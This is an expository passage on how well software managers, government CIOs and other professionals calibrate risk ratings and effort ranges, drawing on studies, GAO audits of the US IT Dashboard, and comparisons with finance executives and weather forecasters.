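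Very long experience may help maintainers predict problems, though the evidence is slight. Eleven of the 54 maintainers had worked in software for more than ten years. None of the six tasks they were confident about ran into major problems, while two of the other five did. Among the remaining 43 maintainers, major problems occurred in 37% of the tasks they were confident about and 38% of the rest. But even if each task had a 37% chance of major problems, all six would avoid them about one time in sixteen. Jørgensen and Sjøberg also noticed that the most experienced maintainers were less over-optimistic, but warned that there were too few cases to be sure.

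### Managers' answers as inputs to a model

Managers' judgements might be more useful as inputs to a formal model than as predictions. In *Characterization of Risky Projects based on Project Managers' Evaluation*, Mizuno, Kikuno and colleagues built such a model from one firm's projects, which developed software for ticket machines, cash machines and shop tills. They call the firm "Company A", but two of them worked for OMRON, a Japanese electronics company.

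Their questionnaire listed 23 possible weaknesses in five areas: requirements, estimates, team organisation, planning and project management. Managers said how far they agreed that each weakness applied, for example that the team had been too optimistic about technical issues or that responsibilities were unclear. The researchers turned the answers into scores from 0 to 2 and averaged them within each area. A statistical procedure then selected estimates (E) and planning (P) as the areas to use in the model:

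Probability that a project is risky = 1 / (1 + e^(5.251 − 2.727E − 3.984P))

A project that scores 1.2 for problems with estimates and 0.33 for problems with planning therefore has a 34% chance of being risky. "Risky" meant roughly that the project had got out of control. An internal group decided which projects were risky by looking at cost and time overruns and interviewing staff.

The researchers built the model from 32 projects carried out in 1996 and 1997, of which 10 were risky. The internal group had been watching all 32 closely, in some cases because the same team's previous project had failed, so 10 in 32 is not the company's usual rate. They classified a project as risky if the model gave it a probability above 30%. This rule classified 27 projects correctly, with four false alarms and one miss, while calling every project safe would have been correct for 22.

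The model then correctly classified eight out of eight projects from 1998, including three risky ones. Its probabilities for these projects give a Brier score of 0.059, compared with 0.238 for giving every project the earlier rate of risky projects, 10 in 32. A later analysis with a similar questionnaire classified 28 of 32 projects correctly, and then 7 of 8 others. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicting Runaway Software Projects Using Bayesian Classification* (2004), Mizuno, Hamasaki and colleagues used a different statistical method and classified 33 of 40 projects correctly.

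These results are less impressive because the managers filled in the questionnaire after their projects had finished, both in the original study and for the 1998 projects. A manager whose project has just overrun has good reason to agree that its estimates were too optimistic. People who know an outcome also tend to think it was predictable all along, and Jørgensen and Sjøberg point out that warning them about this hindsight bias isn't enough to prevent it. The model may therefore have captured how managers describe a project that has gone wrong, which could differ from how they describe one that is about to go wrong. Mizuno and colleagues call their result "rather idealized" and doubt that all managers of live projects would answer honestly.

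### Risk registers and outcomes

Nobody appears to have published a large study comparing the probabilities in companies' software risk registers with what later happened. Official ratings of public IT projects are easier to find, but they apply to whole projects rather than individual problems.

Mäkiaho and Poranen (2018), in *Risks management in software development capstone projects*, compared the risks listed by seven student teams at the University of Tampere in Finland with the problems that occurred. The teams built software for real clients and rated the probability and impact of each risk in a project plan. Of the 34 risks they listed, four (12%) occurred, all related to team members' lack of time. Another eight problems occurred that, by the researchers' count, no team had listed, so the teams had predicted only a third of the twelve problems.

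The researchers describe how the ratings changed over time for only one team. That team lowered its rating of the chance that someone would leave from 2 out of 5 at the start to 1 by the end, but its project manager left. It also raised its rating for "sickness or lack of motivation" from 3 to 5, but that problem apparently did not occur, since the researchers don't list it among the team's problems.

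The same case shows how hard it can be to match problems to a risk register. Mäkiaho and Poranen count the departure as unforeseen, even though the team had been rating that risk. Another team had listed short illness, long illness, burnout and dropout, but they still counted "unavailability of a member" as unforeseen. Only four problems in total were counted as foreseen, so a few decisions like these could change the result considerably.

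Other collections of project risks have different purposes. *Longevity of risks in software development projects* (2021) describes more than 400 risks and about 100 problems that student groups at the University of Minho documented. It uses them to compile a list of twenty risks, which it compares with lists from industry. *Overcoming project risk* (Kendrick, 2003) analyses major problems that hundreds of project leaders described in workshops over ten years. On average, these problems delayed a project by just under seven weeks, which is useful evidence about impact. But the collection includes only problems that happened, so it can't show how often a risk of a given type occurs.

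Jørgensen and Sjøberg use an invented example to show how such a collection can mislead. A project leader has run 18 projects, 12 of which finished late. Ten of the 12 late projects started with an incomplete specification, so the leader concludes that incomplete specifications make delay more likely. But five of the six projects that finished on time also started with incomplete specifications, so 67% of projects were late whether or not the specification was complete.

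A much larger comparison uses company reports instead of project registers. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to describe the risks they face, but they rarely give probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, used a language model to turn these descriptions into 6,109 yes-or-no questions with deadlines and to look for the answers in later reports. About a third of the events happened.

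The researchers set aside 500 questions for testing. Stating the base rate for each gave a Brier score of 0.224. A language model trained on the other questions scored 0.198, and OpenAI's GPT-5, without this training, scored 0.199. The trained model was better calibrated. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 3 percentage points, compared with 8 points for GPT-5.

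These figures don't measure human calibration, because no person rated the risks. Some of the questions, such as whether a company would announce a plan to buy back its own shares, weren't about risks in the ordinary sense. Even the trained model improved on the base rate's score by only about 12%. An improvement that small would be hard to detect in a few dozen risks, so a test of risk registers might need more than that.

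Few companies have suitable records for testing whether predicted problems occur. In *Predicting Cost Overrun Projects with Missing Data*, Motomura, Taki and colleagues worked with Hitachi to predict cost overruns from recorded risk ratings. So many ratings were missing that the researchers designed their method to handle the gaps. Where ratings exist, they often give only a level, with no percentage attached.

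Researchers have also tended to look for the causes of past failures rather than check whether predicted problems occurred. *Risk management does (not) contribute to project success* traces this line of research to the late 1970s and describes its aim as giving managers knowledge they can use in the next project. Such research doesn't require a record of predictions.

### Problems that never happen

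Even a complete register can be misleading, because managers try to prevent the problems they predict. Suppose a manager correctly rates 50 risks at 40% and another 50 at 10%. The company responds to the 40% risks by hiring backup suppliers and training extra staff, which reduces their probability to 10%. It does nothing about the others. If five risks in each group then occur, the manager will seem to have overstated the first group's probabilities fourfold and to be unable to tell likely risks from unlikely ones.

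Suppose a second manager gives the same ratings, but all 100 risks had a 10% chance from the start and the company's responses made no difference. Again, five risks in each group occur. The two managers have identical records, although the first judged the risks perfectly and the second judged them poorly. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the responses, which Jørgensen and Sjøberg note is frequently impossible.

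Managers respond to risks often enough to make it harder to judge their predictions by whether the problems occur. Cranfield University's *Bridging the risk gap* reports that project managers did not actively manage 44% of "knowable" risks on average, which implies that they did manage more than half. Scoring only the unmanaged risks would not solve the problem, since managers probably leave alone the ones they consider least serious.

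The student teams in Tampere took action against about half of their 34 risks, so more than 12% might have occurred if they had done nothing. At the Japanese company, most projects that got out of control later recovered, often with help from senior managers. If that help came early enough to prevent a large overrun, the internal group may have classified the project as safe.

The Norwegian study is less vulnerable to this problem because an outside researcher asked for the predictions, and the department had no formal risk analysis that might have triggered a response. Still, maintainers who felt unsure may have worked more carefully or asked a colleague for help. That could explain some of the 13 tasks that went smoothly despite their doubts.

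## How reliable are official risk ratings of government IT projects?

The United States government publishes a risk rating for each of its major IT projects, which it calls investments. The ratings appear on the federal IT Dashboard, a public website that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) launched in June 2009. By 2012 the site covered more than 700 investments, accounting for about half of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending. Each agency's chief information officer (CIO) rates its investments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on these ratings in 2012, 2013 and 2016.

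### How a CIO rates an investment

CIOs rate each investment from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), the reverse of most risk registers. The Dashboard shows 4 and 5 as green, 3 as yellow, and 1 and 2 as red. According to GAO's *Information Technology Dashboard* (2012), the rating should reflect the CIO's "best judgment" of the risk to the investment's goals. An OMB official described it as a current assessment of future performance, which makes it a kind of forecast. The Dashboard also colour-codes cost and schedule, but it calculates those colours from the gap between planned and actual figures.

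OMB suggests that CIOs consider an investment's performance so far, whether it has qualified staff, how well the project team manages risks, requirements and contractors, and anything else they think important. It leaves each CIO to decide how much risk separates one level from the next. The Department of Defense, for example, regards its major investments as "inherently high risk" and rates them relative to that baseline, so a green investment there could be riskier than a yellow one elsewhere. As with an undefined "level 2", nobody can check whether such ratings are calibrated.

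GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) found that 6 of 17 agencies calculated their ratings with formulas, while the other 11 relied on an overall judgement. The Department of Homeland Security scored each investment in five areas, giving the most weight to requirements (30%) and the least to contractor oversight (9%). People still had to judge many of the scores used in these formulas.

### Few red ratings

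The six agencies in the 2012 audit rated 223 of their 313 investments (71%) green and 12 (4%) red in March of that year. Over the Dashboard's first 34 months, no agency gave more than 12% of its ratings to the two highest risk levels, and Defense and the National Science Foundation gave none. The foundation had no more than five investments, most of them already in operation, but Defense had as many as 87.

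CIOs had never changed the rating of 147 of the 313 investments (47%). Agencies said that many of these were established systems with no new development, whose risk might well stay the same. The way an agency produced its ratings may also have affected how often they changed. The Department of Health and Human Services, which calculated its ratings every month from cost, schedule and other data, had left 21% of them unchanged, while Defense, which rated its investments subjectively every quarter, had left 59% unchanged.

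Of the 166 investments whose ratings changed, 67 ended the period with a lower risk rating than they started with, 68 with a higher one and 31 with the same one. According to GAO, OMB and several agencies warned that a rise in rated risk can be a sign of good management, because the team may have discovered a risk that was there all along.

### Ratings compared with documents

The second audit, GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2013), covered the ten investments with the highest spending at each of eight other agencies. The auditors compared the ratings published during 2012 with internal briefings, performance reviews and similar documents. The ratings were consistent with the documents for 53 investments, partly consistent for 20 and inconsistent for 7.

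For 22 of the 27 investments with discrepancies, the cause had little to do with anyone's judgement of risk. All seven inconsistent cases were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which could not submit ratings automatically for 19 months because it had decided to build the necessary software instead of buying it. Three of its other investments received only one update in the year. Upload failures affected six investments at the Department of Agriculture. Another six, at the Departments of Energy and Justice, stayed on the Dashboard after their agencies had reclassified them, because OMB did not update the public site while the president's budget was being prepared.

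One of the remaining cases does look like a slow response to bad news. By July 2012, the managers of Agriculture's Farm Program Modernization had listed three serious risks, each with a probability of 70%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring was above 90%. In September a senior committee found that the project was off track and unable to resolve its problems. The CIO kept the rating green until November, then changed it to yellow and, in December, to red.

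A rating that matches the agency's documents may still be wrong. If a project team underestimates its risks and the CIO believes the team's briefings, the rating and the documents will agree.

### GAO's own assessments

The third audit focused on investments that planned to spend at least 80% of their 2015 budgets on development, which excluded most established systems. GAO assessed the risk of 95 investments at 15 agencies and compared its results with the CIOs' ratings for April 2015. It chose that month because the audit was just beginning and agencies had had little chance to adjust their ratings in response.

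The auditors took every risk in each project team's risk register and looked up its probability and impact in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a level of risk to each combination of the two. They turned these levels into weights of 0, 1, 3, 9 or 27 and averaged the weights. They rated an investment green if its average was below 3 and red if it was 9 or more. Finally, they moved nine investments one colour towards red because of overruns or critical reports, and none towards green.

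| CIO's rating | GAO: green | GAO: yellow | GAO: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rated 60 of 95 IT investments as riskier than the agency's chief information officer had, 22 as equally risky and 13 as less risky. GAO concluded that the agencies' processes generally understated risk.

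CIOs' greater leniency doesn't fully explain the disagreement. GAO assessed as red 38% of the investments that CIOs rated green, 41% of those they rated yellow and 33% of those they rated red. If CIOs had only been more lenient, GAO should have assessed their red investments as red more often than their green ones. Shuffling the CIOs' ratings at random among the 95 investments would have produced about 24 matches with GAO's assessments on average, two more than the actual ratings did. CIOs rated only 12 investments red, so there could be a modest relationship that these figures don't show, but they provide no evidence that CIOs and GAO ranked the investments in a similar order.

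The audit measured how often CIOs and GAO disagreed about risk, and in which direction. It can't show which side was right or how well calibrated either was, because that would require comparing their ratings with project outcomes. If most of the 23 investments that CIOs rated green and GAO rated red had later finished on time and within budget, the CIOs would have been the better forecasters. In concluding that agencies understate risk, GAO assumed that its own assessments were closer to the truth.

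That assumption may not hold, because GAO took the probabilities and impacts from the project teams, and Homeland Security officials said teams sometimes inflate them to get management's attention. The averaging also makes an assessment depend on how many trivial risks a team lists. A register with one very high risk and two very low ones averages 9, which is red. If the team adds seven more very low risks, the average falls to 2.7, which is green, even though the serious risk remains.

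The nine one-sided adjustments matter less. One of them brought GAO into agreement with a CIO's red rating, so without any of them GAO would still have seen more risk than the CIOs did in at least 52 of the 95 investments.

### Why the two sides disagreed

GAO offered three explanations besides the subjectivity of risk ratings. One was that some ratings were out of date. Agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings in April 2015. GAO's own ratings matched 5 of these (13%), compared with 17 of the 55 that agencies had updated (31%). Twenty-five of the outdated ratings belonged to Defense, which updated its ratings twice a year. Using Defense's next set, from June, would have raised the total number of matches from 22 to 28. Outdated ratings explain some of the disagreement, but GAO also disagreed with more than two-thirds of the updated ratings.

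Three agencies (Education, State and Treasury) could take more than a month to produce a rating, so their April ratings might not reflect the March risk registers that GAO used. GAO's own assessments matched one of their 12 ratings.

Seven agencies did not focus on active risks, the specific problems that currently threatened an investment. Health and Human Services left risk out of its ratings, and the other six checked whether the team followed good procedures, such as keeping its risk register up to date. A team can follow these procedures even when its project is about to fail. GAO's ratings matched 3 of the 23 ratings at these seven agencies (13%) and 19 of the 72 at the other agencies (26%).

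This may also be why formulas did not help. GAO's assessments matched 3 of 26 ratings at the agencies that used formulas and 19 of 69 at the others. Four of the six agencies with formulas did not focus on active risks. Applying the same formula to every project is little use if the formula leaves out the most important information.

The CIOs' offices often gave a different explanation, that they expected the team to cope with the risks. Treasury rated its Post Payment System green even though 20 of the 26 risks in the register had high scores. Its reason was that the project was well run and had kept earlier risks from becoming problems. Agriculture made a similar argument about uncertain funding for its Optimized Computing Environment. These are reasonable grounds for forecasting success if the team's past results are a good guide. GAO replied that playing down high-scoring risks has often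 led to overruns and failed projects.

Even when an agency and GAO gave a project the same colour, their reasons could differ. The Department of the Interior gave a wildfire reporting system a yellow rating because required documents were missing, including a risk management plan. GAO also rated it yellow, but because of cost and schedule overruns.

### Objections and later changes

GAO counted 12 agencies that agreed with its recommendations or did not comment, and three that disagreed. The Environmental Protection Agency had only one investment in the audit, which its CIO rated yellow and GAO rated red. The agency argued that a difference of opinion did not prove that its process ignored risk. GAO accepted this but maintained that the agency might be underreporting the risk. The Department of Defense said that its process already took risk into account and that the law required updates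 only twice a year.

Homeland Security objected to monthly updates because it preferred to review red investments every month, yellow ones every quarter and green ones every six months. This saves effort, but a troubled project wrongly rated green can keep that rating for six months. The Social Security Administration agreed to update its ratings more often but rejected any suggestion that its leaders weren't considering risk properly.

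OMB later dropped its requirement for monthly updates, and agencies changed how they rate investments. Energy began to include active risks in December 2016, Agriculture in November 2017 and Education in 2019. Veterans Affairs documented a new formula in 2021 that uses the average probability and impact of an investment's risks, and Health and Human Services submitted its revised guidance in October 2023. Since November 2017, OMB has also published new ratings while the budget is being prepared, according to GAO. GAO accepted new procedures and counts of updates as evidence that agencies had followed its advice, but neither shows whether the ratings became more accurate.

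### Ratings and outcomes

A direct test would take every rating published in a given month and check which investments later ran over budget, finished late or ended in cancellation. None of the three audits did this. The nearest they came was in 2012, when GAO described three Defense systems with known problems:

| System | Cost increase | Delay | CIO's ratings, July 2009 to March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
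| Air Force accounting system (DEAMS) | about $500 million on $1.1 billion (45%) | 2 years | Low or moderately low risk |
| Army financial system (GFEBS) | none given | 10 months | Moderately low risk |
| Army supply system (GCSS-Army) | about $300 million on $3.9 billion (8%) | about 2 years | Low or moderately low risk |

Defense officials replied that the extra costs were small compared with the department's total IT spending, that its large IT programmes took seven years on average, and that all three programmes had plans for dealing with their risks. GAO pointed out that, under the department's own guide, staff should judge a programme against that programme's budget and schedule. By that standard, the ratings look much too favourable. But GAO selected these programmes because they combined serious problems with low-risk ratings, so they can't show how often Defense's low-risk ratings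 were wrong.

Testing the whole Dashboard would be difficult, partly because agencies can change the plans against which it measures cost and delay. The Social Security Administration used to set new baselines every year, which erased earlier overruns. GAO found that one of the agency's investments had no schedule variance in project reports, although the CIO had found in a review that it was more than a year behind schedule. Agencies also remove investments from the site. The Department of Energy reclassified several supercomputers as facilities, and the Department of Commerce withdrew its satellite ground systems. Together, these investments accounted for $815 million of spending in 2012.

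Ratings can also change outcomes. OMB used them to select troubled investments for review sessions called TechStats, which it credited with cutting costs by $3 billion. Of the 80 investments in the 2013 audit, eight were rated red at some point in 2012, and agencies held high-level reviews of seven of them. One of the seven, the Justice Department's Sentinel system, went from red in May to green in August, either because its managers fixed its problems or because the red rating was too pessimistic.

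Britain has a similar scheme, run since 2025 by the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, for its largest government projects, which include railways and military equipment as well as IT. A green "delivery confidence" rating means that success looks highly likely, amber that it looks feasible despite significant problems, and red that it appears unachievable. These definitions are easier to test than "moderately low risk", but only roughly. If half of the red projects met their original goals, "unachievable" would be the wrong word, but almost any success rate would fit "feasible".

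### Honest mistakes and softened reports

A rating can be too favourable because the rater misjudged the project or chose to present it in a better light. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) calls the first "error", the second "bias" and their combined effect "distortion". In its mathematical model, distortion could create a very large gap between a project's true and reported status, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the amount of bias. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly distinguishes optimism, which it describes as self-deception, from deliberate misrepresentation, which it links to pressures such as competition for scarce funds.

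*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) estimated how often managers slant their reports, drawing on a simulation model, the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. It suggested that 60% of status reports on high-risk IT projects are biased, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. This implies that about 40% of reports are too favourable and 20% are too gloomy.

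These figures are not a count of false reports. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) say in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown. The figures also leave out honest error, because a manager who wrongly believes a project is healthy and reports it as healthy counts as unbiased. A CIO who trusts that manager will publish too favourable a rating without having softened it.

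The audits contain some evidence that Defense deliberately softened its ratings. In briefing slides for its 2011 ratings, the department identified a need to "balance" them and warned that yellow or red ratings could lead to a review by OMB. Officials also told GAO that they used red only for investments the department planned to restructure or cancel, or had already restructured or cancelled. A red rating therefore recorded a decision that managers had already made and gave no early warning. GAO concluded that the department was "masking significant investment risks".

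For most of the 60 investments that GAO later rated as riskier than the CIO had, the audit doesn't show whether the CIO misjudged the risk or deliberately understated it. Teams may even have caused some of the gap by exaggerating the risks in their registers to attract attention.

Closer auditing can backfire by making project teams report more defensively. Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people about nine IT projects in one US state, all of which answered to an oversight board. Some teams considered the auditors' scrutiny unfair and unhelpful, and responded by reporting defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and examined the reports more closely, which made the teams even more defensive. The interviews show that officials can misreport a project's status even when they know auditors will check it, but they don't show how common this cycle is.

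## How often does actual effort fall inside the ranges that professionals give?

An effort range is easier to check than an official risk rating, because anyone who knows how many hours the work took can see whether the total falls inside the range. In an invented example, three developers estimate the same five tasks. Each expects every task to take 100 hours and gives a range meant to contain the actual effort with 90% confidence.

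| Task | Actual hours | Developer A's range | Developer B's range | Developer C's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90–110 | 85–165 | 90–120 |
| 2 | 110 | 90–120 | 85–165 | 90–120 |
| 3 | 130 | 80–150 | 85–165 | 90–120 |
| 4 | 160 | 70–180 | 85–165 | 90–120 |
| 5 | 250 | 60–230 | 85–165 | 90–120 |
| Hit rate | – | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Average relative width | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Developer C is almost certainly overconfident. True 90% ranges would contain the actual effort for two or fewer of five tasks less than 1% of the time. The single misses by A and B are little evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated developer would miss at least one of five tasks about 41% of the time.

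Relative width here is the width divided by the most likely effort, as in most of the studies below, rather than by the midpoint. A and B have the same hit rate and average width, but A's ranges are more useful. A gave narrow ranges to the tasks that went to plan and wide ones to those that didn't, so the correlation between A's relative widths and estimation errors is 0.97. B gave the same range every time, which doesn't help a manager decide which task needs spare time. Real developers could not match A's correlation. Jørgensen warns that even perfect ranges would not correlate very highly with errors, because effort depends partly on chance.

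### Student programmers

The earliest study of such ranges that later researchers cite is *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997). In two experiments, advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to complete particular programs. Their ranges were meant to leave a 1% chance that the actual time would be shorter and a 1% chance that it would be longer. The ranges should therefore have contained the actual time in 98% of cases, but they did so in about 60%.

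Some students were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but both groups gave ranges that were much too narrow. Splitting the work into subtasks did not help, and neither did changing the wording or order of the questions. Jørgensen and colleagues write that attention to the minimum and maximum, and training in setting them, raised the hit rate to about 70%. The improvement came from a procedure that encouraged students to set generous limits. Connolly and Dean found that general training in estimation had no effect on the narrowness of the ranges. Even with the procedure, about 30% of the outcomes fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have.

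### Activities in real projects

The students' tasks took less than a week each, so Jørgensen and colleagues looked for ranges from larger projects in their Study A. They examined more than 100 projects at six development organisations. About 30% of the projects had ranges for individual activities, but only three had records of actual effort under the same headings, and even for those the researchers had to split and combine some entries. Nobody could therefore have checked how accurate the ranges were in most of the projects that used them.

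The three projects took about 400, 500 and 1,800 hours and had 49 activities between them. Developers typically gave a minimum and maximum for their own tasks, and the project leader adjusted any that looked unrealistic. Nobody attached a percentage to the ranges, but effort outside them was supposed to be very unlikely. The hit rates were 33%, 44% and 21%, which works out at 16 of the 49 activities. (Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, give a combined rate of 35%, which would be 17.)

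Study A also covered 13 student projects, each lasting about three months. The teams gave 90% ranges for 195 activities, and the average hit rate was 62%. Only three teams had hit rates above 75%. The students did better than the professionals, perhaps because their course had covered overconfidence or because nobody expected precise ranges from beginners. But the two groups did different work, and only the students' ranges had a stated confidence level.

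The width of a range did not usefully predict a large error. Among the professionals' activities, the median relative width was 0.51 when actual effort fell inside the range and 0.54 when it fell outside. For the students' activities, the medians were 1.05 and 1.14. The correlations between width and error in the three industrial projects were 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, none of them statistically significant. In one of these projects, the average relative width was 0.35, but it would have had to be about 3.0 for 90% of the ranges to include the actual effort. For a 100-hour activity, that could mean replacing a range of 85 to 120 hours with one of 20 to 320.

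Despite these poor ranges, the estimates of total effort for the three projects were off by only 15%, 6% and 13%. The activities that took longer than expected must have largely offset those that took less time. Bad activity ranges may therefore matter little to a manager who only cares about the total, but they are a bigger problem for one who uses them to decide which activities to watch.

Three projects are a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Companies that log effort carefully may well estimate better than most, so the usual hit rate could be even lower.

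### Twenty professionals and one project

Study B tested ranges for a whole project. Twenty professionals at the Norwegian division of an international e-commerce developer read the specification of a project their company had carried out, without knowing how it had gone. The project had taken about 2,400 hours, nearly twice the original estimate of 1,240. Each participant first gave an estimate and a 90% range alone, then joined a team of four to agree on a common one. Every team had a project manager, a software developer, a user interaction designer and an engagement manager, who handles contracts and customer relations.

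All twenty estimators underestimated the project, with estimates from 220 to 2,286 hours. Only two of their ranges contained the actual effort of 2,400 hours, and both came from engagement managers. The highest maximum from any developer was 1,200 hours, half the actual effort, and the highest from a project manager was 2,200 hours.

Two of the five team ranges contained the actual effort. The teams did better than individuals because they raised their average estimate from 1,088 hours to 1,548. They did not allow for more uncertainty, since their ranges had an average relative width of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for individuals. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, tried averaging the four members' minimums and maximums instead. None of the resulting ranges contained the actual effort, because almost everyone's maximum was too low.

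All these ranges were for the same project, so Study B is much weaker evidence about hit rates than 25 separate tests would be. If this was the one project in ten whose effort is far from what was expected, perfectly calibrated estimators could all have missed it. The project's leader reported no exceptional problems, which makes this explanation less likely.

Some of the individual ranges also did not overlap. On one team, the project manager gave 268 to 332 hours and the engagement manager 1,400 to 2,300. In the published figures, no single value falls inside more than 11 of the 20 ranges, so the hit rate could not have exceeded 55%. The five teams' ranges agreed far more after discussion. All five included 1,300 to 1,473 hours, but the actual effort was about 900 hours above that overlap.

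### Results from other companies

Estimators can also miss because they expect too much work. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen had seven teams at a large consultancy estimate two of its projects, which took 1,340 and 766 hours. The teams were overconfident, choosing confidence levels that averaged 86% when only 6 of their 14 ranges (43%) contained the actual effort. In six of the eight misses, the actual effort was below the team's minimum.

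Some of the teams' misses were narrow, and lowering every minimum by 10% and raising every maximum by 10% would have increased the hits from 6 to 9 (64%). The teams also had only four hours for both projects and could not talk to the customer, but a well-calibrated team would have given wider ranges to allow for this.

The best evidence from ordinary work is *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, in which Jørgensen asked estimators for 90% ranges on 47 projects at two medium-sized Norwegian companies. The ranges contained the actual effort 74% of the time. If the true rate were 90%, a result this low would occur only about once in 500 times. Each project had its own outcome, unlike the ranges in Study B, so this result is a more reliable measure of how often professionals' ranges contain the actual effort. Wider ranges were weakly correlated with larger errors (0.26), but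 in a sample of 47 this could be chance.

Jørgensen and Moløkken also mention 18 projects in which 90% ranges for activities contained the actual effort 64% of the time. Their short paper gives no breakdown by project. They were working on Study A's 16 projects at about the same time, so the two sets probably overlap. It is therefore safer not to count the 64% as separate evidence.

Hit rates also vary greatly between people. Jørgensen's 2019 paper gives individual results from an earlier experiment in which 14 professionals each gave 90% ranges for the same 30 maintenance tasks, which another organisation had already completed. All 14 had hit rates below 90%, and the average was 66%. Individual rates ran from 10%, for someone whose ranges had an average width of a fifth of their midpoint, to 87%, for someone whose ranges were eight times as wide. People who gave wider ranges generally had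 more hits, but width was a poor indicator of which tasks were uncertain, as the average correlation between a person's widths and errors was −0.08.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group of researchers in Norway in the early 2000s. More recent data give some indication of how wide ranges may need to be. Shape of Code's *Over/under estimation factor for 'most estimates'* (2022) analyses 8,252 estimates for tasks of a few hours at most. About 68% of tasks took between half and twice the estimated time, and about 95% took between a quarter and four times. A 95% range for a two-hour task would run from half an hour to eight hours, a relative width of 3.75. The professionals in Study A gave ranges with an average relative width of 0.5, though their activities were much larger and may have been more predictable. The newer data contain only single-figure estimates, so they can't show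 whether today's developers would give wide enough ranges.

### Finance chiefs and weather forecasters

Finance executives, like software professionals, give narrow ranges. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts from finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies. From 2001 to 2011, the executives gave 80% ranges for the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Their ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time overall, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters.

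Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data to 2017 and found that the hit rate had fallen to 24% in the later years. Over the whole period, the executives forecast a return of about 5% on average, which matched the market's actual average, so they were not too optimistic about shares in general. But they badly underestimated how much returns vary from year to year.

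Width was a better indicator of whether a range contained the return here than in Study A. The median range was 18 percentage points wide when it contained the return and 9 when it didn't. However, the thousands of forecasts cover only a few dozen quarters, and everyone surveyed in a given quarter faced the same market. For example, none of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that contained the following year's crash.

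Weather forecasters do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, had five experienced forecasters give 50% and 75% ranges for high and low temperatures. The 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45.5% of the time in Denver and 53.9% in Milwaukee. The 75% ranges contained it 73.5% of the time in Denver and 79.4% in Milwaukee.

At the Denver office, the forecasters' central estimates were off by 3.8°F on average, compared with about 9°F for the typical temperature for the month over the previous five years. They were therefore doing more than repeating what was normal for the season.

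Hit rates for 75% and 98% ranges are hard to compare directly, so the table gives estimates of how many times wider each group's ranges would have to be for the hit rate to match the stated confidence. These estimates rely on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the range.

| Forecasts | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Width needed, as a multiple of actual width |
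|---|---|---|---|
| Student programmers' tasks (Connolly and Dean) | 98% | 60% | 2.8 |
| Student project activities (Study A) | 90% | 62% | 1.9 |
| 47 company projects (Jørgensen) | 90% | 74% | 1.5 |
| Finance executives, 2001–2017 (Boutros and colleagues) | 80% | 31.5% | 3.2 |
| Weather forecasters, Denver (Murphy and Winkler) | 75% | 73.5% | 1.0 |
| Weather forecasters, Milwaukee (Murphy and Winkler) | 75% | 79.4% | 0.9 |

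For the finance executives, a direct comparison gives almost the same result. Their ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, but the actual figure was 17.1, which is 3.1 times as large. The bell curve works less well when a few tasks go extremely wrong. In Study A, the ranges for one industrial project had a relative width of 0.35 but needed a width of 3.0, almost nine times as large.

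The ranges for the 47 company projects contained the actual result more often than the finance executives' ranges did. This may be because a project team can drop features or simplify the work to stay within its range, whereas a finance executive can't influence the stock market.

Weather forecasters have several advantages over both. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, groups that avoid overconfidence, such as weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horses, make many similar predictions and quickly learn the results. The forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee also averaged more than five years' experience of stating probabilities.

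The forecasters also answered a different kind of question. They first chose a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to be above or below, then repeatedly split each side into two equally likely parts. They never had to name a minimum or maximum, and their widest ranges were meant to cover 75% of outcomes. Software professionals who give 90% ranges have to judge much rarer extremes. The comparison shows that people can give well-calibrated ranges, but it can't separate the effect of the forecasters' practice from that of the method.

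### From effort ranges to risk ratings

People who give narrow effort ranges won't necessarily misjudge the probability of a single event. A manager who gives a 90% range chooses limits to fit a fixed probability, whereas rating a risk means estimating the probability of a given event.

This difference could matter a lot, since another experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues suggests that people asked for a range pay little attention to the stated percentage. But changing the question doesn't always remove overconfidence. In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen asked five student developers and ten professionals for the probability that the effort would fall within fixed limits, such as 90% to 110% of their estimate. Most of them were still overconfident, even though this task is closer to rating a risk.

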